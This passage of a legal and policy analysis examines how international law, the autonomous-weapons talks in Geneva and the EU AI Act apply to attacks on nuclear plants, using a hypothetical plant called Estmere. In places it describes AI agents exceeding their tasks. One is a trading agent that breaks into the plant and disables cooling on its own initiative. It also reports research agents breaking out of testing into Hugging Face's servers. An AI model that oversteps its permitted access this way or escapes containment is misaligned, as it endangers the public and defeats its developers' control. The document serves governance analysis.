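On 17 May a drone carrying a large explosive charge damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed backup power from diesel generators. In the June statement to the IAEA board (2026), Grossi called an attack on any nuclear facility "a no-go, taboo". In July Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the United States of attacking the construction site of the Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant. The organisation called the strike a violation of international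 law, according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site*, 2026).

Iran has told the IAEA's board that the United States and Israel carried out 17 waves of strikes on its inspected nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. Dawn reports that Iran called the strikes war crimes and acts of aggression. D'Alessandra finds that most international law experts reject the American justifications for the 2026 campaign, largely because a threat must be imminent before a state may act in self-defence. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) takes the opposite view. This dispute concerns the decision to go to war, so it would have been much the same if autonomous weapons had dropped every bomb.

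### Attempts to ban attacks on nuclear facilities

Diplomats have tried several times to write a dedicated rule for nuclear facilities. In 1979 the Soviet Union and the United States proposed a treaty against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Other states at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, wanted the treaty to prohibit attacks on nuclear facilities as well, since bombing a reactor could have the same effect.

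By 1992 the negotiators had a draft with three options. According to Christ, states could promise never to attack the facilities covered by the treaty, never to attack or threaten any nuclear facility, or never to spread radioactive material by attacking covered facilities. The third option would still have allowed attacks that spread no radioactive material, such as bombing an empty reactor. The negotiators never chose one, which Christ attributes more to competing priorities than to a basic disagreement. Attention did shift to terrorists with dirty bombs after the attacks of September 2001, but states had argued for years about whether to include nuclear facilities at all, so disagreement must have played some part. Australia tried to revive the talks on radiological weapons in 2014 but could not get consensus.

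The IAEA's General Conference has gone further in words. After the attack on Osirak, it suspended technical assistance to Israel. A 1982 motion to suspend Israel's membership rights fell short of the required two-thirds of the votes. In 1983 the conference declared that states should explicitly prohibit all armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations. Mayhew reasonably calls these resolutions a form of political pressure, but the pressure has been weak recently. In September 2025 Iran deferred its own draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites until the 2026 conference, Newsday reports. Members adopted none of the five traditional resolutions at the 2026 conference, according to the Russian mission's account in РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026).

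In a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan each promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. Only two governments had to agree, and each had facilities within the other's reach. The agreement covers both military and civilian facilities, so the negotiators did not have to settle which ones were peaceful. The two governments have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, but the agreement does not provide for inspections.

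African states also undertook, in Article 11 of the Treaty of Pelindaba, not to attack nuclear installations on the continent "by conventional or other means". The treaty makes Africa a zone free of nuclear weapons. Few of these states had nuclear installations or any reason to bomb a neighbour's. In both cases, the parties gave up an option they had little wish to keep. Israel and the United States have used force to stop nuclear programmes, and a global ban would require them to give that up.

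In January 2025, during a thaw between Saudi Arabia and Iran, Christ proposed a non-attack agreement that would bind each country only while the other kept its nuclear inspection commitments, so that neither would be helpless if the other built a bomb. Iran's retaliation in the 2026 war has since reached Saudi territory, so the agreement would now be more useful but harder to get. Mayhew doubts that any worldwide ban is achievable for now. He thinks amending the treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones would be comparatively easy, and he also proposes a voluntary code of conduct that could cover cyberattacks.

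The existing agreements cover an AI agent that a government sends, even without a clause on AI. If India used one to damage a Pakistani reactor, it would be taking an "action aimed at" that reactor. The agreement would not cover an Indian company's agent that reached the same reactor without anyone having aimed it there.

### When an AI agent's attack counts as a state's act

In peacetime the host state would have to show that the attack was the neighbour's act and that it broke a rule. Articles completed by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001 set out the general law on when an act counts as a state's own, and courts treat much of that law as customary.

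A state is responsible for what its officials do, so if the neighbour's intelligence officers told an AI agent to switch off Estmere's pumps, the operation would be the state's act. The commission's articles do not settle whether the state would also be responsible if the officers told the agent only to copy documents and it shut down the pumps on its own initiative. But states are responsible for officials who exceed their instructions, and it would be odd if they could escape responsibility because a tool had exceeded them. The articles also contain no general requirement of intention, so a state could be responsible for an attack for which no individual was guilty.

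A private group's acts, by contrast, count as the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operations and did not accept funding and training as enough. A government that only paid for a group's AI agents would probably not be responsible for what they did at Estmere. There would be even less basis for holding it responsible for the trading firm's agent.

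Estmere's host state may find it hard to tell these cases apart. Its analysts might see only that the intrusion came from servers in a neighbouring country with which it has bad relations. If they mistook the trading agent for an intelligence operation, their government could retaliate against a state that knew nothing about the intrusion. Records from the firm or the AI developer might clear up the mistake if somebody found them in time.

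### Which rule the attack would break

No peacetime rule specifically covers cyber operations against civilian nuclear plants, as the lawyer Priya Urs told a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2023. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity of Civilian Nuclear Infrastructure*, an automatically generated summary of the session, records how she and other speakers applied the general rules.

A state may not use coercion to intervene in another's affairs. Urs argued that disrupting nuclear power production can be coercive, because it stops a government from carrying out its energy policy, whereas spying on the plant may not be. That reasoning works for an agent ordered to shut Estmere down, but it is less convincing for the agent sent to copy documents, because the people who sent it did not want to force the host state to do anything.

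Sovereignty would suit that case better, since the argument there is about effects. France regards any cyber operation that has an effect on its territory as a violation. According to another speaker, Tomohiro Mikanagi, the United States, Germany and Japan require some level of harm, while Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule. He thought a cyberattack on a nuclear facility would probably be unlawful because its effects could be so severe. If an agent wrecked the cooling system and caused a radioactive release, the attack might also breach the UN Charter's prohibition on force. If it only shut down the reactor for an afternoon, Britain and France could reach opposite conclusions about whether the attack was lawful.

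These prohibitions apply to the trading firm's agent only if its attack counts as an act of a state. If it does not, the remaining possibility is that the neighbouring state should have stopped the attack.

### Due diligence

In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in its waters in 1946. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It reasoned that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. This principle is the basis of due diligence, which requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent harm but not to guarantee that none will occur.

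The Corfu Channel case is a helpful precedent for an attack that an AI agent starts on its own, because the court held a state responsible without identifying the culprit. If Estmere's government tells its neighbour in the morning which server the agent is running on, the neighbour has to do what it reasonably can, such as ordering the cloud company to disconnect the server. If the duty applies, leaving the agent running until the next day would probably breach it.

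Whether due diligence applies is disputed. Mikanagi noted that states have not defined it clearly, are unsure whether it covers cyber operations, and have not clearly applied it to nuclear security. Under a voluntary UN norm from 2015, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" by computer. Strictly speaking, only states and international organisations commit such acts, so the norm does not clearly cover a private firm's AI agent.

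The knowledge requirement is harder to apply. OpenAI needed nine days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a government would usually know less than the company running the agent. A host state could argue that its neighbour should have known, particularly if earlier intrusions had come from the same firm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that a state can breach the duty if it should have known, but most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent such attacks in advance. On their view, the neighbour would not have to license or supervise AI agents. Its duty would begin only once it knew, or should have known, about the attack on Estmere, when the agent might already have reached the pumps.

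## The talks on lethal autonomous weapons

The commander who launches autonomous drones near Estmere already has to obey the law of war. Since 2013, governments have debated whether autonomous weapons need further rules. Case Lackner and Zarka were referring to these talks when they wrote that related topics were under discussion elsewhere. Governments have now agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon and plan to draft an international instrument by 2028, which may or may not be binding. Whether the description or the instrument would apply to an AI agent in a power plant's network depends on the wording.

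### How the talks work

The CCW consists of a general treaty from 1980 and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to join, so a new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can stop the others from opening negotiations.

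The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held expert meetings in each of the next three years. They set up the Group of Governmental Experts at their 2016 Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. One principle advises governments not to anthropomorphise the technology.

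In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls the past decade's progress limited. He blames distrust between states and a debate that treats a binding treaty as the only outcome worth having.

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That last phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined their proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, he says the group spent 30 days in formal session over three years before adopting its report in September 2026.

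### The agreed elements

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as a system that combines at least one weapon with other technology and can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A system still qualifies if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if it only damages objects. Delegates argued over single words in this description, and Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reported that they disagreed about "identify" in September 2025.

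At the final session in September 2026, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the definition. According to an automatic UN transcript, it depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and did not adopt them. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If military personnel have picked out a particular enemy formation, a weapon sent against it apparently falls outside the definition. If they specify only a category, such as air-defence radars, and the weapon finds the individual radars itself, the weapon is a LAWS.

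The December text prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use in compliance with the law of war. It also prohibits using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. Most of this repeats existing law. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said at the final session that it read "must" throughout the document as referring only to a state's existing duties.

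The December text also had a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that could not comply with the law of war. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, shows that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that In den Bosch feared "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

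Human control was the most disputed issue. Under the December text, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To do this, commanders should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and somebody should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself.

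The United States objected that human control was a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. It also argued that states interpreted the phrase differently and that treating judgment and control as one standard would make this worse, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel raised a similar concern in September 2026, when the chair proposed reordering the phrase to read "control and human judgment". Israel said the older wording might suggest that a person has to supervise the weapon continuously. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Both countries' remarks are in another transcript from the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

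At the same meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, said that the law does not necessarily require humans to control the weapon directly, but that they must control its effects in the particular attack. This answers Singapore's objection, since a ship's crew can decide in advance where and for how long an air-defence system may fire. It is less reassuring when a weapon searches for targets over a wide area for hours.

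The December text also says that states should review new weapons for legality, test them in realistic conditions and train the people who use them. It says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals stay responsible for their decisions about LAWS, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the text, states must act against violations involving LAWS by people under their jurisdiction, and have some means of investigating incidents.

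In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report follows the same outline. Austria found the result well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France pointed out that the text was only a collection of elements for a possible instrument, and Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further.

### Nuclear plants, hackers and terrorists

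The December text does not mention nuclear facilities, dams or other installations containing dangerous forces. It also does not mention cyber operations or terrorists. In den Bosch's summary of the final version mentions none of these subjects.

Some of the general wording would still apply. Armed groups can be "parties to armed conflict", so a rebel army fighting a civil war has to obey the same rules on distinction and precautions. A commander could use the limit on a weapon's area of operation to keep it away from a reactor, but the text does not mention reactors, so she would have to think of this herself.

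The group had already said in one of its 2019 principles that governments acquiring new weapons of this kind should consider the risk that terrorists obtain them and should protect them against hacking. That principle covers the theft or hijacking of a government's weapon, not the use of an AI agent to break into someone else's power plant. Still, it shows that diplomats can discuss non-state attackers in the CCW when they want to.

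They have had reasons to do so again. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that armed groups may obtain or modify autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and that criminals or terrorists could use them too. In September, Armenia asked for language on the risk that such weapons might be diverted to other users after a transfer. The paragraph that In den Bosch deleted would have helped a little, but it covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, so it would not have covered a lawful drone that a terrorist group stole from an army.

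Side events at the talks have also focused on physical weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists one at the March 2026 session on a field manual from a UN research institute. The manual offers realistic scenarios for applying the law of war to LAWS in the air, on land and at sea. The announcement does not mention scenarios on computer networks.

### The November 2026 decision

The experts could only make recommendations. In their report, they asked the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. According to a count by Stop Killer Robots, 66 of the 128 parties, just over half, had told campaigners or each other by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Under the consensus rule, a majority cannot make decisions.

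Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and prevented formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegations carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) bases this account on reports by Politico and NPR, which say the final agreement came at 4:30 on the Saturday morning.

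The parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on LAWS. The conference's president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had refused the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the drafting to settle which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows but could regulate. Jurist reports that states will decide only at the end whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

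The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the group moves from listing elements to drafting an instrument, a step Russia and the United States had resisted. But the countries that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028.

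### Why states disagree

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol in November. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Panama argued, among other things, that if no human controls a weapon, a court may be unable to work out who is legally responsible for a war crime.

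The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but be full of civilians by the afternoon, and a weapon programmed to attack it might not detect the change.

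Earlier versions of the rolling text contained the restriction on targets, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it. The ICRC did not mention power plants in this argument, but the restriction would matter a great deal at Estmere. A civilian nuclear power plant is never a military objective by nature. It can become a military objective only through the way an army uses it, for example by drawing electricity for military operations. The ICRC's rule would therefore forbid a LAWS to target the plant in any circumstances, without mentioning nuclear energy. It would not protect Estmere from drones searching for the radar next door, since a military radar is a military objective by nature.

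Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The argument about reducing harm is plausible for some weapons, since a machine can be more precise than a frightened soldier, but it does not explain why states should avoid banning those that would increase it.

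The United States prefers voluntary norms. It wanted the experts to detail what existing law requires and which measures help armies comply, which it thought would produce a more uniform understanding than a new concept of control. American forces also have a direct interest in the result, as the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Türkiye went further than most and said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

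Britain, France and Germany fall between these camps. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the states resisting binding rules. Its delegation stressed human judgment, which commanders exercise before an attack and apply through limits on the weapon and where they use it. Britain also wants the work to stay in the CCW, where it can draw on military and technical advice. France called in November for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

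The governments in these talks are arguing about how armies should use weapons. Neither side has taken a position on AI agents that attack civilian infrastructure, so people who want rules for such agents cannot assume they have support from either side.

### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, where Russia can block them, and turn to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Assembly passed its third resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, after 156 states voted for the draft in its disarmament committee. Stop Killer Robots (2025) highlighted the draft's call on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

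The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) takes a broader view of the law than the CCW does. It affirms that the UN Charter, human rights law and the law of war all apply to autonomous weapons. Human rights law applies in peacetime, so this approach could cover police use of armed robots. However, the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and a future treaty based on this one would still be about weapons.

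The Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A group of willing states could also negotiate alone, as states did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. Blanchard also names regulation outside the UN as an option if the current process ends.

A treaty of this kind could be stricter, and its supporters could finish it sooner. But Russia and the United States never joined either of the earlier treaties, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from the one on mines because they feel threatened by Russia. If Estmere's neighbour stayed outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, the treaty would not restrict that neighbour's drones. Joining a CCW protocol would also be voluntary, but military powers that helped write it would have less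 reason to refuse.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, In den Bosch said in March that the deadline would realistically be missed.

### Which of Estmere's attackers the elements cover

The AI-assisted attack is clearly outside the definition of a LAWS because no machine selects or engages a target; people choose Estmere and switch off the pumps themselves.

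In the delegated attack, the man with a grudge leaves almost everything to his agent, so the agent looks much more like an autonomous system. But a LAWS must include a weapon, and the text does not specify whether software can be one. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of international law and cyber operations, treats software as a weapon of war if somebody designs or uses it to injure people or damage objects. On that view, an agent that wrecks pumps could qualify, but one that only reads the plant's files could not, because it damages nothing. Lawyers disagree about an agent that turns off a pump without harming it.

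The exception for specific targets creates a further difficulty, because the man chose the target himself when he named the Estmere plant. If he had only told the agent to do as much damage as possible to the country's electricity supply, the agent would have chosen the plant, and the definition would fit better. But such a vague order would also make his intention harder to prove under criminal law.

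Even if the agent met the definition, the man would not be fighting a war. The CCW's parties extended the convention to civil wars in 2001 but excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The December text placed the definition "within the scope of the application of the CCW", but that phrase was in brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not yet accepted. During the September talks, Panama and Bangladesh wanted the rules on use to refer to international law generally, while Israel wanted them to refer only to the law of war. The summary of the result by In den Bosch refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", so the rules would still not cover an attacker in peacetime.

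Terrorists would be outside for the same reason, unless their campaign was large and organised enough to count as an armed conflict. A drone that searches for targets by itself would fit the definition even if terrorists owned it and sent it over Estmere's fence. But the elements are mostly instructions to governments on how to review weapons, train soldiers and maintain a chain of command, and a terrorist group will not submit its drone for legal review. States can at best keep such weapons away from terrorists and stop attacks in time. The group of governmental experts dropped the paragraph that came closest to covering the first of these.

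The talks were set up for cases like the state attack, at least if it takes place in a war. The neighbouring state's radar-hunting drones are LAWS in the full sense. The commander would have to limit where and for how long they operate, and could not use them unless she could anticipate and limit their effects, which would be hard with a reactor 300 metres from one of the radars. These requirements make the general rules more specific, which is useful for armies that have no detailed procedures for such weapons.

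A drone that the neighbour sends to hit the reactor building may not be a LAWS, however advanced its navigation, because a person has selected that building. Only the existing rules on attacking nuclear plants would then protect it. The elements would also not apply if the neighbour's intelligence service released an AI agent on Estmere's network in peacetime, even if the agent counted as a weapon.

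The trading firm's agent fits one part of the definition better than the other attackers do. Nobody set the parameters of its target or knew that it would have one. It identified Estmere, chose it and disabled its cooling without any human involvement. In den Bosch's point that purpose does not matter might also seem to bring the agent under the definition, since it could find and attack a plant even though the firm bought it to trade electricity.

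The trading firm's system is still office software, and the capability test applies only to a system that includes a weapon. If every program able to break into a computer network counted, the definition would cover most of the leading AI models, which no delegation suggested. The measures on human control would make little sense for the trading firm either, because they are meant for people who have decided to use force and are trying to keep it within bounds, such as a soldier who activates a LAWS. The trader wanted higher profits and had not decided to attack anything.

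The talks cover an AI that attacks a plant on its own initiative only if it was already a weapon and a soldier had launched it. The neighbour's drone, sent to destroy radars, might mistake Estmere's generator building for a radar, or change its own mission in flight and attack the plant. No human would have ordered or intended either attack. The rules on testing, changes to mission parameters and deactivation are all meant to prevent attacks like these.

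The rule on accountability creates no new responsibility. It says that people remain responsible "in accordance with applicable international law", so it only preserves whatever responsibility exists under other rules. The careless trader is probably innocent under both nuclear conventions, and applying this rule to him would not change that. SIPRI (2022) found that although nobody disputes that humans must stay responsible for autonomous weapons, the policy debate had paid little attention to how to hold them responsible in practice.

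### What nuclear security law could borrow

The definition would be useful if states removed the reference to weapons. The IAEA could then use it to add autonomous systems to its definition of a threat, covering any system that can identify, select and attack a facility without human intervention, whatever its purpose. In den Bosch's insistence on capability suits regulators, who can test for it. Using the same words in a criminal offence would be a mistake, because they would cover every developer of a capable model.

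Regulators could apply the duties of human control to the AI systems that plants themselves use. Besides limiting which computers an AI maintenance assistant can reach, Estmere's staff would need a way to switch it off quickly, and it should not be able to change its own task. The ICRC's distinction is also useful because a technician cannot follow every step that a fast AI system takes, but the plant can make sure that the system cannot stop the cooling. Much of this is already good practice in computer security, so the main advantage of using these duties is that 128 governments have accepted their wording.

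If the firm had followed these duties, they would also have stopped the trading agent, because it could not have left the electricity market's systems. But nuclear regulators have no authority over an electricity trader, and diplomats working on weapons have shown no wish to regulate one.

An accountability clause would be the easiest to copy. The parties to the amended Convention could declare at their next conference that using AI does not relieve anybody of responsibility for sabotage. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, applies the same idea to war crimes, treating the human as the one who commits the crime and the autonomous weapon as the tool. Such a declaration would remove what little doubt there is about the man with a grudge. A clause that covered the trader would have to say what he should have done, such as restricting the agent's access to other people's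 networks, and what the consequences are if he did not.

States disagree about the terms that nuclear rules might borrow from these talks. Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgment create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant control. Canada regarded the measures as dependent on context and not as cumulative obligations, while Bangladesh wanted them to be clear duties. A nuclear regulator that wrote "control and human judgment" into its rules without further detail would leave its rules open to the same disagreement, so it would do better to adopt the specific measures without the phrase.

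### Waiting for Geneva

Case Lackner and Zarka were right that the talks concern a related topic, but nobody has asked the Group of Governmental Experts to deal with autonomous attacks on power plants. Its new mandate is about an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, and its members already have trouble agreeing on drones. The danger is that officials responsible for nuclear security will hear of discussions in Geneva on "autonomous weapons" and assume that they cover such attacks.

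Officials who waited for the group would wait until at least 2028. If states then chose a binding protocol, governments would still have to ratify it. Its rules would cover soldiers in wartime, so Estmere's regulator would have no more guidance than it has now on a trading firm's AI agent.

There is still a reasonable case for patience. It took more than ten years for governments as different as Russia, the United States, China and Austria to accept one description of an autonomous weapon. If nuclear diplomats in Vienna wrote their own definition in the meantime, the two could conflict, and a drone over Estmere might count as autonomous under one treaty but not the other. Blanchard's argument for incremental work also supports patience. He reports that some policymakers value even non-binding texts because they influence behaviour and give later treaties a foundation.

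This is a good reason to use the group's vocabulary where it fits, but a weak reason to wait, because most of the useful vocabulary already exists. The experts agreed on the definition and the measures of control in September 2026. Drafting in 2027 and 2028 may change them, but the largest open questions are which weapons to prohibit and whether the text will be binding, and neither much affects how a power plant should defend itself against software. The IAEA's member states could adopt the agreed terms in their guidance now and adjust them later. They would have to decide for themselves how to handle an agent that is not a weapon and that nobody sent.

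## General AI rules and the developers of AI

Case Lackner and Zarka's footnote also pointed to the wider debate on AI governance, which is mainly about the companies that build AI systems. Before the trading agent found Estmere, an AI company had trained the agent's model, tested how it behaved and decided to sell it. A nuclear regulator can order Estmere to isolate its pumps, but has no say in any of those decisions.

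In April 2025, Case Lackner and Zarka wrote that a legal infrastructure for AI safety and governance did not yet exist. There is still no worldwide treaty, but developers of the most capable models now have binding duties in the European Union and in some US states.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Companies that supply such models must test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

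The Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that sent its own agent into Estmere's network would therefore not have to follow the Act.

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The office's staff is small for the job. Before those powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety.

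Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed the part on safety. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. If they supply models in the EU, they must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

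The relevant part of the code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must assess the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear "attacks or accidents", and the risk that it enables large cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. They must also consider loss of control, where humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". (The chapter's fourth risk, large-scale manipulation of people, matters less here.)

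A delegated attack on Estmere could come under either of the first two headings. The text under the nuclear heading covers "weapons or materials", so a developer might test whether its model helps people build a bomb but overlook power plants. The trading agent fits loss of control better, since nobody was using it to attack anything.

The chapter also tells developers to look for "lawlessness" in a model, meaning that it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have. The trading agent fits this description well, and a developer can test for lawlessness without deciding whether the model is guilty of anything.

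The chapter deals with theft of the models by describing an outside attacker comparable to ten professional hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Nuclear security officials would recognise this as in effect a design basis threat, although this one is published. The chapter's definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems". The IAEA's definition of a threat still covers only people, and its member states could borrow the chapter's wording.

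### Reporting an incident

Under the code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If Estmere's staff restarted the pumps within an hour, the disruption would hardly be irreversible, so the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach would probably apply.

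The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. After a delay like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face case, a report could meet the deadline and still reach the authorities two weeks after the attack. The report would go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to the national authorities for AI. The code does not require anyone to tell Estmere's nuclear regulator.

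The later reports may be more useful. Developers must analyse the cause of an incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it and keep the records for at least five years. If nobody ordered an attack and police had no treaty basis for requesting evidence about it, those records could be their best source, provided the AI Office were free to share them.

The trading firm has none of these duties, because the chapter applies to providers of models and not to companies that build products from them. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. Those rules could apply to software that Estmere installs, but not to software that trades electricity.

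### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The July break-in at Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents were an early test of the Commission's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

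Bloomberg then reported that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the agents were still in testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for such work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the systemic-risk duties begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

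Lawyers disagree about whether this settles the matter. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company keeps for itself. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and tests them against the exemptions, finding the one for scientific research particularly complex. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training (Arnold & Porter, *Generally Speaking*, 2025). On that view, a company cannot wait until release to meet its duties.

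The lifecycle argument is convincing for a model that the company already sells or later sells. It is weaker for a research model that is never released, because there may be no release for the duties to apply to. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions". That phrase may not fit this incident, even though it involved Hugging Face's actual servers, because the Act uses it for planned trials outside the laboratory and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay offline.

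The timing also raises a question, because the agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the Commission could impose fines only from August. The underlying duties had begun to apply a year before the Commission gained that power.

If the companies are right, the Act is weakest while a model is being tested before release, which is a dangerous time. A developer's newest model is usually its most capable, and testers often run it with the fewest safeguards. An agent that got out of such a test and into Estmere's network would be as hard to stop as one on sale to the public, and perhaps harder.

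Reporting duties have a similar weakness. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. In the case of the German wiki, The Next Web found no obvious reporting deadline for an incident in which a model behaved in a way nobody intended but caused no measurable harm. If an agent entered Estmere's office network, looked around and left, that would be such an incident, and nuclear security officers would want to know about it.

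### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join. Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle, and must have ways to identify and reduce risks. The treaty binds states, which decide whether to apply it directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies' AI in some other way. Parties report to a conference of the parties, and no court or inspector enforces the treaty.

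The treaty does not cover national defence. A party may also exclude activities that protect its national security interests, although they must still comply with international law. These two exceptions cover most of what a neighbouring state might do to Estmere.

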